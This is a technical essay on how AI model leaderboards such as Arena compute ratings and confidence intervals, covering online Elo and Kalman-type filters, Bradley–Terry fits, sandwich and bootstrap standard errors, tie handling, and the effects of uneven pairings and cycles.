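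Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, developed Glicko for populations of tens of thousands of chess players, for which a full statistical fit was too slow to run regularly. Glicko needs no iteration, and it gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, describes Elo's fundamental weakness as treating all players' ratings as equally precise.

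Glicko processes results in batches called rating periods. According to *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023), it works best with about 5 to 10 games per player in each period. A model with a few hundred battles a day would reach that number within an hour. A filter that updates after every battle avoids the need for rating periods.

Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which lets the amount of drift vary between players and over time. This helps if most players are stable and a few change quickly, but it makes the calculation iterative. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) calls Glicko-2 flawed in practice because it can give players bad incentives. This is a serious problem for a website where people play for rating points, but probably a smaller one for an arena that picks the pairings and hides the models' names.

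Elo is also a simplified Kalman filter. In *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, Szczecinski and Tihon (2021) derive several rating systems by storing progressively less of the filter's information. The full filter keeps a variance for each player and a covariance for each pair, which describes how the errors in their ratings are related. Glicko and TrueSkill, a system for online games, keep only the variances. A simpler version uses one variance for all players, and holding it constant gives the constant K of online Elo. They consider a shared variance reasonable if all players have played about the same number of games, as in a sports league. An AI arena doesn't meet this condition because it adds new models all the time.

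The main reason for dropping the covariances is that chess and gaming populations have thousands or millions of players. For the 427 models on Arena's list, the full version would need only about 91,000 variances and covariances, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

All these filters need a value for q. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, choose it as a separate task, taking the value that makes the recorded results most probable. They warn that a filter with the wrong settings can misjudge current ratings badly. For an arena with a log of its votes, estimating q is better than guessing K.

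### Averaging ratings and refitting history

Another option is to run online Elo with a fairly large K and publish the average of each model's recent ratings. Averaging over N battles leaves a noise variance of about 4s²/N. If the true rating follows a random walk, the average also lags behind it, which adds about qN/3 to the mean squared error. With q = 0.01, the best window is about 6,000 battles and gives a typical error of 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.9 points from the best constant K.

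The K of the underlying rating then hardly matters, as long as its time constant is much shorter than the window. K = 4 would work. The arena also gets a fast rating alongside the slow one, and a large, lasting difference between the two is a sign that something has changed. The drawback is that choosing the window requires the same knowledge of drift as choosing K.

Zanetti also proves that, with high probability, the average of the Elo ratings over a long period is close to the average of the true ratings over that period, even if the true ratings occasionally jump. However, the theorem's error bound is no smaller than the bound for a single rating, so it does not establish that averaging reduces noise when ratings drift. Only the approximate calculation supports that claim.

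Online methods process each result only once, but later results can change what an earlier one implies. If a newcomer beats model A and then turns out to be very strong, the loss is weaker evidence against A than it first seemed. Coulom proposed Whole-History Rating in 2008 to make use of this. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model with strengths that change over time, and computes the most probable rating history of every player from all the games. In Coulom's experiments, it predicted results better than Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and a method that gives old games less weight. It takes more computation than these systems, but adding a game took less than a thousandth of a second. An arena with a complete log therefore has little computational reason to prefer online Elo.

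*Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) combines game results with information about individual moves. On a large set of real games, its ratings responded to changes in skill significantly faster than Elo ratings did and stayed in line with them over the long term. This avoids the trade-off because the extra information from each game reduces the lag without a larger K. A battle between two AI models has no moves, so an arena would need some other information, such as how strongly the voter preferred the winner.

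### Rules that adjust K automatically

A run of surprising results suggests that a model has changed, so the rating system could raise K for a while and lower it again when its predictions improve.

In a master's thesis at UCLouvain, *Predicting sports outcomes*, Rochet (2026) tested this idea against a carefully chosen constant K. Nine of the methods searched for the K that would have worked best on past results. Another five used formulas based on uncertainty, the variance of the outcome, persistent prediction errors, the volatility of the rating, or the detection of a sudden change. The tests covered thirty simulated scenarios, including fixed strengths, steady drift, shocks, random walks and oscillations, in leagues of 4 or 20 players.

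Some adaptive methods did well in some scenarios, but none was stable enough to replace the constant K. Results from EuroLeague basketball supported the same conclusion. Runs of surprising results can come from chance as well as from a real change in strength, so a rule that raises K after every such run also adds noise to ratings that were already accurate.

The seasons in these tests had only a few dozen matchdays, which is very little evidence for detecting a change. With thousands of battles per model, a rule might separate drift from luck more reliably. Still, the thesis is a reason to start with a constant K and require evidence for anything more complicated. It is a weaker argument against Glicko-type filters, whose main benefit is that they treat new and established models differently.

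### How the votes reveal a bad K

An arena can check its K without knowing the true ratings. For each vote in its log, it takes the rating gap just before the battle and compares the predicted score with the result. Szczecinski proposes refitting the scale of the expected-score curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/(400 × f)))

The arena chooses the factor f that makes the recorded votes most probable. If f is 1, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If f is 2, those odds require a gap of 800 points, so the displayed gaps are twice as large as they should be.

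The factors of 1.13 (for K averaging 20) and 1.45 (for K = 60) from Szczecinski's simulation are values of f fitted in this way. They are above 1 because luck spreads the ratings out. Most of the effect comes from the ratio

1 + error variance / variance of the true ratings

which is 1.34 for K = 60. The rest comes from averaging the S-shaped curve over the possible true gaps. The full formula gives 1.14 and 1.41 for the two cases, although the paper prints 1.10 and 1.40. Either way, the theory is close to the fitted values.

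The effect also appears in real chess. Szczecinski cites a 2011 analysis by the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found a factor of about 1.25, so a player who is 100 points ahead should expect a score of 61% instead of 64%.

This ratio is why one factor for a whole arena can be misleading. In a field as spread out as the simulated one, K = 4 would give a factor of about 1.02. But for a group as close together as Arena's top fifteen, with a standard deviation of 10 to 11 points, the same K would give a factor of about 4. The gaps between leading models could then be four times too large on average, even if the check on all votes looked nearly perfect. An arena should therefore repeat the fit on battles between models of similar strength.

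A factor below 1 means that the displayed gaps are too small, usually because the models started from equal ratings and K is too small for them to have moved apart over the number of battles played. Szczecinski used this method to detect that FIFA's men's ranking had not converged. Draws change the scale of the prediction model used there, so the expected factor without estimation error is 0.78 instead of 1. The fitted factor was 0.54.

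By 2020, about two years after FIFA adopted an Elo-type formula for its ranking, no team had played enough matches to cover one time constant. By 2024, 80% still had not. FIFA uses a K of only 5 or 10 for friendly matches, and at K = 5 the time constant on FIFA's scale is about 208 matches.

However, a factor near 1 does not guarantee a good K. Noise and incomplete convergence push the factor in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out. The factor also shifts if votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

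A more direct test is to replay the log with several values of K and see which predicts the next vote best. Each vote is predicted before it affects the ratings, so the arena can use the whole log. It should refit the scale for each K, since otherwise a large K predicts worse partly because its rating gaps are too wide.

The differences in predictive accuracy are small. For equal models, noise in the ratings increases the average logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, by about K/(8s) per vote. That is 0.003 at K = 4, compared with a loss of 0.693 for predicting 50% every time. Showing that K = 4 is worse than nearly noise-free ratings takes roughly 3,000 votes, which a large arena collects easily. If a small benchmark doesn't collect that many, the formulas are a better basis for choosing K than a replay.

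### When online updating is still the right choice

Online updating makes sense when competitors change between games and the rating should show their current strength. Arena uses an online score in RedTeam Arena, a game in which people try to get AI models to produce a target phrase. Its Agent Arena project, which ranks models together with the tools and frameworks they use, fits its ratings to all results at once.

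RedTeam Arena rates players, models and target phrases together. It compares the player's strength with the combined strength of the model and the phrase. After each game, all three ratings move to make the result more probable. This is Elo with three ratings per game instead of two, and an optional penalty that pulls ratings toward zero.

Arena's post argues in general that online scores are useful because they adapt when the data change, but it does not explain why this project uses them. The argument fits the game well because people get better with practice and learn which tricks work. A player's first attempts are therefore weak evidence of how good that player is now, and a fit that gives all games equal weight would underrate someone who has improved. Players also like to see their rating change right after a game.

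The same reasoning does not apply to the models in the game, as long as their weights stay fixed. Arena's published formula applies one learning rate, which plays the role of K, to all the ratings. The best K is about 22 for a player who improves steadily by 100 points over 100 games, but 0.2 for a model that wanders by 10 points over 10,000 games. If both used 22, the model's rating would have a typical error of about 44 points. Separate values of K for players, models and phrases would avoid most of that error.

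## How arenas fit ratings and compute their standard errors

Chatbot Arena first computed its ratings with online Elo, and they moved more than its operators wanted. LMSYS tried to find a K small enough to keep the ratings stable and large enough for new models to climb quickly, but no constant K does both well. With K = 1, the typical error is 9 points, but it takes about 2,100 battles against equal opponents to remove 95% of the error in a model's starting rating. Three of the sixteen models listed in the December 2023 announcement had fewer votes than that.

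As a stopgap, LMSYS ran online Elo on the same votes in 1,000 random orders and combined the results, which gave stable scores. At K = 4, vote order shifts the result of a single run by up to about 19 points, but it shifts an average of 1,000 runs by only about 0.6 points. LMSYS also took its confidence intervals from the spread of the 1,000 runs, and later judged them too wide. They were in effect intervals for a single run of online Elo, while the published score was much more stable.

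### What the 1,000 orderings measured

The variance of a single online rating, sK/2, has two sources. One is chance in the votes that the arena happened to collect. For a model with n votes, this contributes about 4s²/n, the same as for a rating estimated from all n votes at once. The other is the order of the votes, since the last few hundred count most. Shuffling the recorded votes changes only the order, so the spread between the runs leaves out the first source:

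variance between orderings ≈ sK/2 − 4s²/n

The approximation holds once the model has several time constants' worth of votes. Oddly, it makes the interval grow slightly as votes come in. At K = 4, a model with 1,041 votes, the smallest number in the announcement, would get an interval of about ±30 points, while GPT-4-Turbo, with 7,007 votes, would get ±36. The actual chance error in the votes corresponds to about ±21 points for the first model and ±8 for GPT-4-Turbo.

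The announcement gives no value for K, so these figures are only an illustration. But at any constant K, the interval's width depends mainly on K and hardly at all on the number of votes. With K below about 2.7, the interval for the model with 1,041 votes would have been too narrow instead of too wide.

LMSYS moved from online updates to a Bradley–Terry fit, reasoning that an AI arena, unlike a chess federation, has the complete record of games in one place, and that most of its models stay the same. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings, so the main gain was in the confidence intervals, which were now correctly wider for new models with few votes than for established ones.

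### From a table of votes to ratings

The fit starts from a table with one row per battle, recording the two models and the score. Arena first removes some rows. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. In October 2025 it began dropping the rare battles that paired a model with itself, and in January 2026 it made its other filters more consistent, including the one for conversations that reveal a model's identity.

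Each row then becomes an equation with one column per model. The column for model A contains +1, the column for model B contains −1, and all the others contain 0. Multiplying these entries by the models' coefficients and adding up gives A's coefficient minus B's. The S-shaped curve turns this difference into an expected score p. Statisticians call the whole procedure logistic regression, and any standard statistics package can do it. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the total of

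−w × [score × ln p + (1 − score) × ln(1 − p)]

over all battles. The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual result, so a confident wrong prediction is costly.

The weight w corrects for the arena matching some pairs more often than others. In a 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS sets w to one divided by the probability of drawing that pair. If one pair meets three times as often as another, each of its votes has a third of the weight, so the two pairs count equally in total. The weights matter only if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right, because otherwise every pairing would be consistent with the same ratings. Arena relies on the weights for its claim that uneven sampling does not bias the scores.

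The table can have more columns for other influences on the vote. Arena uses such columns in leaderboards that correct for the style of an answer. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Arena found that users in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Two additional columns estimate these biases to keep them out of the models' ratings.

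Only differences between ratings matter, so the fit also needs a fixed point. The 2024 paper sets the first model's coefficient to zero, while *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets the average of all coefficients to zero. The choice doesn't change any prediction, but it can change the intervals. If one model is the fixed point, its rating has no error by definition, and the uncertainty about its strength becomes part of every other model's interval.

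The last step is to multiply the coefficients by s and add a constant.

### The sandwich standard error

The fitted ratings make each model's expected total score equal its actual total. A different set of votes would have changed the totals slightly, and the ratings with them. A rating's standard error estimates the size of this chance variation in rating points.

For one model whose opponents' ratings are already known, the formula is

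standard error = s × √(Σ w² × (score − p)²) / Σ w × p(1 − p)

where Σ means adding up over all the model's battles.

The difference score − p is how far a single vote's result was from the prediction. The variances of independent votes add, so the sum of the squared differences estimates the variance of the model's total score. The square root of that variance is the typical chance error in the total. Each vote's weight is squared because doubling the weight doubles the vote's effect on the total and quadruples its contribution to the variance.

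The denominator measures how quickly the expected total rises with the rating. The faster it rises, the more precisely the observed total determines the rating. Battles between very unequal models add little to the denominator, because p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0 or 1. The factor s converts the result to points.

With many models, the opponents' ratings are also uncertain, and the sums become matrices. The variances of all the coefficients are on the diagonal of

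A⁻¹ B A⁻¹

where B contains the squared surprises and A the slopes. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimate because B lies between two copies of A⁻¹. The entries off the diagonal describe how the errors of different models are related.

Many programs report a simpler standard error by default. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and there are no ties, the squared surprise averages p(1 − p), and with equal weights the formula reduces to s/√(Σ p(1 − p)). In this version, the variability of the votes comes from the model, while the sandwich standard error uses the votes themselves. The sandwich version therefore stays valid even when the model's probabilities are wrong, a result LMSYS credits to Huber (1967) and White (1982). In that case it measures the chance error around the best-fitting ratings, but not how badly those ratings describe people's preferences. It still assumes that the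 votes are independent.

If a model faces only equal opponents and has 1,000 decisive votes of equal weight, every surprise is +0.5 or −0.5, so the squares add up to 250, and the square root of that sum is 15.8. The denominator is also 250, so the standard error is 173.7 × 15.8/250, or 11.0 points. The rough formula from the first section, 2s/√n, gives the same result. At 10,000 votes, it gives 3.5 points, or a 95% interval of ±7. Against opponents who are 200 points weaker or stronger, the standard error is 17% larger, and at 400 points it is 74% larger.

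### The bootstrap

After the 2023 switch, Chatbot Arena first computed its intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws n votes at random from the n recorded votes, putting each one back after drawing it. Some votes appear twice or more, and about 37% do not appear at all. The arena fitted the ratings to this sample, repeated the process many times, and used the spread of the fitted ratings to estimate their error.

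The bootstrap resembles the 1,000 orderings of the votes, but it changes which votes are counted instead of their order. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ratings in any order, so shuffling the votes would produce an interval of zero width. The bootstrap spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of votes, as a standard error should.

The bootstrap and the sandwich estimate the same quantity, and both assume independent votes. In the 2024 paper, LMSYS compared them by replaying 213,576 real votes and by running a simulation. In the replay, the sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones. Both kinds of interval covered the target every time, but this is weak evidence in their favor. The intervals were deliberately wide because they had to be right for all models at once, and the target was the fit to the full dataset,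 which included the replayed votes. LMSYS called this measure of coverage less meaningful than the one from the simulation.

In each of 20 simulated trials, the researchers drew true coefficients for made-up models at random, generated votes from them, and checked how often ordinary confidence intervals contained the true values. Coverage was close to the intended level regardless of the number of models, but the intervals were wider when more models shared the same number of votes. In a comparison on similar simulated data, the bootstrap and the sandwich gave intervals of almost identical width.

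The formulas and code therefore work when their assumptions hold. The simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the test could not show the sandwich estimator's main advantage or reveal any damage from dependent votes. The test was also easy because the coefficients came from a distribution between 0 and 1, which kept all the models within 174 points of each other. Arena's real models differ by well over 250 points.

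LMSYS chose the sandwich estimator over the bootstrap because its intervals were smaller in large samples. Since the two methods gave such similar intervals, speed seems the better reason. The sandwich estimator needs one fit and one formula, while the bootstrap repeats the fit hundreds of times.

### What Arena-Rank changed

The 2024 paper chose the sandwich formula for its intervals, but LMArena's public FastChat code still used the bootstrap. LMArena's later announcement of Arena-Rank lists closed-form intervals, which are computed directly from a formula, as a replacement for the bootstrap. The announcement does not name the formula, but it is presumably the sandwich.

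The other statistical change was a reweighting feature, which LMArena said ensures fair treatment of models with fewer battles. The new package also uses software that compiles the calculation and computes derivatives automatically. This software and the new intervals together made the package more than 30 times as fast.

The package prepares the data and fits the model in separate steps, so a researcher can prepare the votes once and fit many versions of the model. This makes it easier for outsiders to check how much a rating depends on a particular choice, such as how to treat ties.

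### Ties

Ties are common. Arena's text ranking has one version with ties and one without, so the difference in their vote counts is the number of ties. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes with ties and 3,309 without, a tie rate of 23%. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, the rate was 34%. These figures probably include votes where the user marked both answers as bad.

A tie between equal models is no surprise at all, because the score of one half is exactly the expected score. It adds nothing to the sum of squared surprises. If a fraction d of the votes are ties, then the variance of a fitted rating is

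(4s²/n) × (1 − d)

The same factor, 1 − d, applies to online Elo. A tie between equally rated models doesn't change their ratings, so each battle adds less noise on average, and the stationary error variance falls from sK/2 to (sK/2) × (1 − d).

With 25% ties, the standard error for 1,000 votes falls from 11.0 points to 9.5. The sandwich formula accounts for this. The simpler formula, which derives the variance from the win probability, still gives 11.0, about 15% too high. Its intervals are therefore too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

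Counting a tie as half a win makes the standard errors smaller without adding information about which model is better. It pulls every average score toward one half. For closely matched models, this multiplies the rating gap by 1 − d compared with a fit that ignores ties, where d is the share of battles that end in ties. The standard error is multiplied by the same factor, so the gap is the same number of standard errors wide in both fits.

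Arena's two versions fit this pattern. Carbon's interval was ±10 points with ties and ±13 without, while its lead over Llama 3 70B was 249 points with ties and 356 without. A 20-point gap therefore means something different in each version, and wider intervals alone don't make the version without ties less precise.

Arena discards a converted chat if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from these chats is a win for one side. Each of these votes adds more variance than the average vote from an ordinary battle. As their share of all votes grows, gaps between ratings may also widen slightly, even if nobody's preferences change.

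Other models predict ties instead of splitting them. Ameli and colleagues tested several on 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes for 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 assumes that voters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. If equal models tie 20.4% of the time, the threshold is about 72 points on the Elo scale. In Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio

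a : b : ν√(ab)

where a and b are the strengths of the two models and ν sets how common ties are.

Davidson's model is close to Arena's method because its likelihood depends on each AI model's results only through its wins plus half its ties, which is the score Arena uses. The total number of ties matters only for estimating ν. When two AI models are equally strong, the Rao–Kupper model also gives no more information about the gap between them than half-win scoring does. But the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models can predict how often two AI models will tie, which a plain Bradley–Terry fit cannot do.

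With a single tie parameter for the whole arena, the error in fitting ties exceeded 10%. Some pairs tie more often than expected from their ratings, for instance because both models give similar answers. Ameli and colleagues therefore let this parameter vary between pairs, by giving each model several numbers that describe its tendency to tie. This reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude and also made the fit to wins and losses much better.

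Some caution about that improvement is warranted because the paper's main version has 20 tie parameters per model, or 2,580 in total, for 3,455 pairs of models. With so many parameters, a close fit to the recorded votes is expected. The paper also reports better predictions, which is stronger evidence. The choice of method matters less for the ranking itself. The top models kept stable positions under all the methods, while models lower down moved more. The largest differences between rankings came from another extension, which lets the randomness of the vote vary from pair to pair.

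### Comparing the formula with Arena's published intervals

Arena also uses its published intervals to compute a range of possible ranks for each model. The figures below come from the text ranking shortly before Arena added Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November 2026. The two formula columns assume equal opponents and equal weights.

| Model | Votes | Ties | Formula without ties | Formula with ties | Published |
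|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Molmo 2 8B | 819 | 27% | ±23.8 | ±20.3 | ±21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 23% | ±10.4 | ±9.2 | ±10 |
| Muse Wonder | 12,696 | 26% | ±6.0 | ±5.2 | ±6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20,779 | 24% | ±4.7 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,469 | 24% | ±3.2 | ±2.8 | ±4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 84,375 | 24% | ±2.3 | ±2.0 | ±3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 156,876 | 34% | ±1.7 | ±1.4 | ±4 |
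| Claude 3 Opus | 194,909 | 32% | ±1.5 | ±1.3 | ±3 |

Up to about 20,000 votes, the formula with ties matches the published interval to within a point. The published intervals are a little wider, as expected, because opponents are not all equal, their ratings are uncertain, and the fit also estimates the additional bias terms from the same votes.

Arena does not explain why Molmo 2 8B is an exception to the 1,000-vote minimum. Later filtering could have removed some of the model's votes. Among the other models in the top 315, the smallest vote count was 1,964.

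For the models with the most votes, the formula gives intervals that are far too narrow. Llama 3 70B has almost 157,000 votes, but its interval is about as wide as the formula with ties gives for 15,000 to 25,000 votes. The number of votes alone cannot explain this, because an Anthropic model rated 1414 has about 154,000 votes and an interval half as wide, at ±2.

One likely cause is the weighting. An older model collected most of its votes against other models of its time and has few votes against many newer ones. If the fit weights all pairs equally, those few votes strongly affect its rating. Suppose a model has 150,000 votes, with 140,000 against one half of its opponents and 10,000 against the other half. Weighting the two halves equally makes the variance as large as that of about 37,000 equally weighted votes.

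The second likely cause is the link between old and new models. The published scores put all models on one scale, so a 2024 model's score depends on how well battles connect its generation to later ones. If few battles connect them, the scores of the whole older group could be a few points too high or too low, and more votes between older models would not reduce that error.

The published intervals are consistent with such a shared error. No model rated between 1270 and 1400 points had an interval narrower than ±3, although several had more than 100,000 votes. An error that two old models share cancels in the difference between their ratings, so that difference may be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Readers cannot calculate how much more precise it is because Arena's table does not include the off-diagonal entries of the sandwich covariance matrix.

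The simple formula is a good guide for new models, where uncertainty matters most for the ranking. For a model with 50,000 votes or more, it is better treated as a lower limit on the standard error.

### How many votes an online rating is worth

The error of a constant-K rating can now be expressed in votes. Its variance is sK/2, and the variance of a fit to N votes is 4s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

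N = 8s/K

The effective number of battles is 347 at K = 4 and 43 at K = 32, however many the model has fought. Ties do not affect the comparison, because they reduce both variances by the same factor. The effective number is twice the time constant, which makes sense because old votes lose weight in an online rating over roughly that period.

Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes is already almost three times as much evidence as a K = 4 rating can ever hold.

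An arena could try to match a large fit by choosing a much smaller K:

| Votes in the fit | Standard error | K with the same error | Battles to remove 95% of a starting error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 347 | 18.6 points | 4 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 1.4 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 0.14 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 points | 0.014 | 150,000 |

The last column is always one and a half times the first. Online Elo needs a K of about 0.14 to be as precise as a fit to 10,000 votes. After 10,000 battles at that K, 14% of the starting error remains. A model that entered 100 points away from its true rating would still be about 14 points off on average, which is four times the standard error of the fit to the same votes.

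## Unequal pairings and selective listing

The arena decides which models meet and how often, and developers have some say in which models appear on the leaderboard. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes correctly, uneven pairing affects only the precision of the ratings. Otherwise, it also changes the ratings that the fit would reach with unlimited votes, and the standard error does not include this change because it covers only chance.

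### Pairing when the Bradley–Terry model holds

Suppose an arena uses N votes to estimate the rating gap between two equally strong models, A and C. If all the votes come from direct battles, the estimated gap has a variance of 4s²/N. If half come from battles between A and B, a third model of the same strength, and half from battles between B and C, each of those two gaps has a variance of 8s²/N. The variances add, so the estimated gap between A and C has a variance of 16s²/N. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is 3.5 points for the direct estimate and 6.9 for the indirect one. Both estimates are centered on the true gap, and their standard errors correctly reflect the difference in precision.

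For models of similar strength, the variances of estimated rating differences combine like resistances in an electrical network. Each pair of models that has met is a wire, and more battles between them lower its resistance. Variances add up along a chain of models, and a second route between the same two models reduces the variance of their estimated difference.

If no chain of battles connects two groups of models, the rating gap between them cannot be estimated. If one group won every battle against the other, the gap has no finite estimate, because moving the winning group further ahead always improves the fit. More votes within each group do not help in either case.

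### Three models with more than one correct gap

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is consistent, but the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit all three win rates. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. Two such gaps would put A 141 points ahead of C, and A would then win 69% of their battles.

The fit has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which pairs are common:

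| Battles in the log | Fitted gap between A and C | Predicted win rate of A over C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only A–B and B–C | 141 points | 69% |
| All three pairs equally common | 94 points | 63% |
| A–C ten times as common as each other pair | 74 points | 60% |
| Only A–C | 70 points | 60% |

The models do not change between the rows. With 10,000 battles per pair, the 95% intervals are about ±10 points in the first row and about ±6 in the second, so they are far from overlapping. In the first row, the fit reproduces both recorded win rates exactly, so no test on that log could detect a problem.

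Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the true log-odds do not add up along chains of players, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses pairings with exactly one route between any two players, so the rating gap between them is the sum of the log-odds along that route. In the example, pairing only A–C and B–C gives A and B equal ratings, while pairing only A–B and A–C gives B and C equal ratings.

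Reweighting the games can settle which of the possible ratings an arena reports. In 2024, LMSYS defined its target as the ratings that would fit best if all pairs were equally common, a definition that makes sense even if Bradley–Terry is false. In the example, this fit gives a gap of 94 points between the top and bottom models however unevenly the arena pairs them, provided that all three pairs have met. But it still predicts win rates of 57%, 57% and 63% for the three pairs, when the actual win rate is 60% in each.

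The equal-pairs target also depends on which models are in the arena. If the arena has ten models that behave exactly like B instead of one, the gap between A and C rises from 94 to 130 points, because the direct A–C battles are now only one pair among many. A company that enters many similar models can therefore shift the gaps between other companies' models, even with perfect reweighting and unlimited votes.

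### Cycles

Hamilton and colleagues also use a method that splits any table of log-odds into a part that a single rating per player can explain and a cyclic part. With equal weights, a player's rating in this split is the average of its log-odds against everyone, counting zero against itself. In the example, this puts A ahead of B by 47 points and ahead of C by 94. The remainder is a loop of about 23 points from A to B to C and back to A. A table can therefore have a cyclic part even when the models don't beat each other in a cycle.

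In a real cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If the favorite in each pair wins 60% of the time and all pairs are equally common, the fit gives all three the same rating. If C and A never meet, the fit puts A 141 points ahead of C, although C would win 60% of their battles.

To look for such patterns, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, compared Elo with a system that gives each player several numbers instead of one and can therefore represent cycles. On battles between types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, the richer system predicted results better, with an average logarithmic loss of 0.6847 against 0.6898 for Elo. On votes from Chatbot Arena it did not:

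| Method | Average loss per Arena vote |
|---|---:|
| Glicko | 0.6602 |
| Elo | 0.6607 |
| TrueSkill | 0.6611 |
| Several numbers per model | 0.6611 |
| Separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.6931 |

Richer systems often do worse on small datasets because they have more parameters to estimate, but each Arena model had about 23,000 battles on average. Even the best version of the richer system, chosen with hindsight, was barely better than the best Bradley–Terry fit. This comparison would have revealed strong cycles among many of the models, but it might have missed weak cycles or cycles confined to a few models.

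### Does Bradley–Terry fit arena votes?

Tang and colleagues also tested the Bradley–Terry model directly, on 1,493,621 battles among 129 AI models. They split the battles at random into two halves and used the first half to construct two extra predictors for each battle in the second. If Bradley–Terry is right, the two AI models' ratings already contain everything useful for predicting the result, so the extra predictors can improve the fit only by chance. The test compares the actual improvement with what chance would produce.

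The first version of the test used the two models' ratings from the first half as the extra predictors, and it failed to reject Bradley–Terry on the Arena data. The second version used predictors that can represent cycles, and it rejected Bradley–Terry with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that an improvement at least that large would occur about once in a thousand tries if Bradley–Terry were right. A cautious reader might double the p-value to 0.002 because this was a second attempt, but that is still strong evidence.

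This procedure assumes that results in one half of the data did not affect the pairings in the other half, which may not be true in an arena that picks pairs based on earlier votes. A further version therefore used each model's online Elo rating from just before the battle, and rejected Bradley–Terry far more decisively (p < 10⁻¹⁰). However, online ratings reflect recent form, so changes in the models' strengths over time could also explain this result.

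With 1.5 million battles, a test can detect deviations too small to matter, but the table of losses doesn't show that these deviations are that small. Ratings can predict individual votes almost as well as the true probabilities do and still depend heavily on the pairings. In the three-model example, the equal-pairs fit has a loss only about 0.002 per vote higher than the true probabilities, yet the choice of pairs moves the gap between A and C by as much as 71 points.

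*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a later paper, suggests one source of the misfit. It tests the rule of one score per model on Arena votes and links the rule's failure to how similar the two models' answers are. Similarity changes the scale of a comparison, so the same rating gap can mean different win rates for different pairs, even when no models beat each other in a cycle. The paper finds no sign that heavy sampling of newly launched models causes the effect. It also cites a 2026 paper by Xing, which found that Arena votes violate the one-score rule overall.

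### When pairing reverses the order

Tang and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally common, the fitted ratings rank the players in the same order as their average win rates. That order is correct if a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. If the stronger player is only guaranteed to win most games between the two, the order can be wrong even when all pairs are equally common.

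With arbitrary pairing, the order can be wrong even for players who meet the stricter condition. In the paper's example, five players are numbered from strongest to weakest. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games, and both beat player 5 in 99%. But player 3 meets only player 5, while player 2 meets players 1 and 4. Player 2's fitted rating relative to player 5 therefore depends on player 4, who beats player 5 only 51% of the time.

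It puts player 3 about 640 points ahead of player 2. The researchers simulated 10,000 games and computed 90% bootstrap intervals. Relative to player 5, player 2's interval ran from about 125 to 203 points and player 3's from about 726 to 813. These intervals do not reveal the problem. The example is extreme, however, since few pairs of leading AI models have win rates near 99%.

Real arenas pair models very unequally. In the Chatbot Arena data, the ratings of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models met other strong models more often than by chance.

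### Arena's sampling policy

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, each public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new and leading models. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can involve a model that only its developer and Arena can identify. Arena may retire a model if, for example, it is no longer available, has a newer version, or has cheaper and better competitors.

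Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models, though it still allows adjustments. In an earlier policy, from May 2025, LMArena set a sampling weight of 5 for new models until they had 3,000 votes, 3 for the top ten, and 1 for a model after its release. If the arena draws both models in proportion to these weights, two new models meet 25 times as often as two models with a weight of 1.

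Weights like these would do limited harm if they stayed fixed. The proof by Tang and colleagues also covers arenas that draw the two models in a pair independently, so the fitted order would still match the order of average win rates against that mix of opponents. But the weights change as models age, and models enter and leave, so the complete log mixes many periods with different pairings and the result no longer applies.

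To address unequal pairings, Arena uses weights that make all pairs count equally. According to its policy, "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". When Arena introduced its current weights in July 2025, it reported wider confidence intervals and expected more ties in the ranking.

Weighting the votes cannot make up for a pair of models that has never met, and retiring models guarantees that there are many such pairs. In the votes that Ameli and colleagues analyzed, the 129 models formed only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. The conditions that LMSYS gave in 2024 for valid intervals on pairwise win rates require every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection and the selection probabilities to settle down over time. An arena that retires old models and keeps adding new ones meets neither condition.

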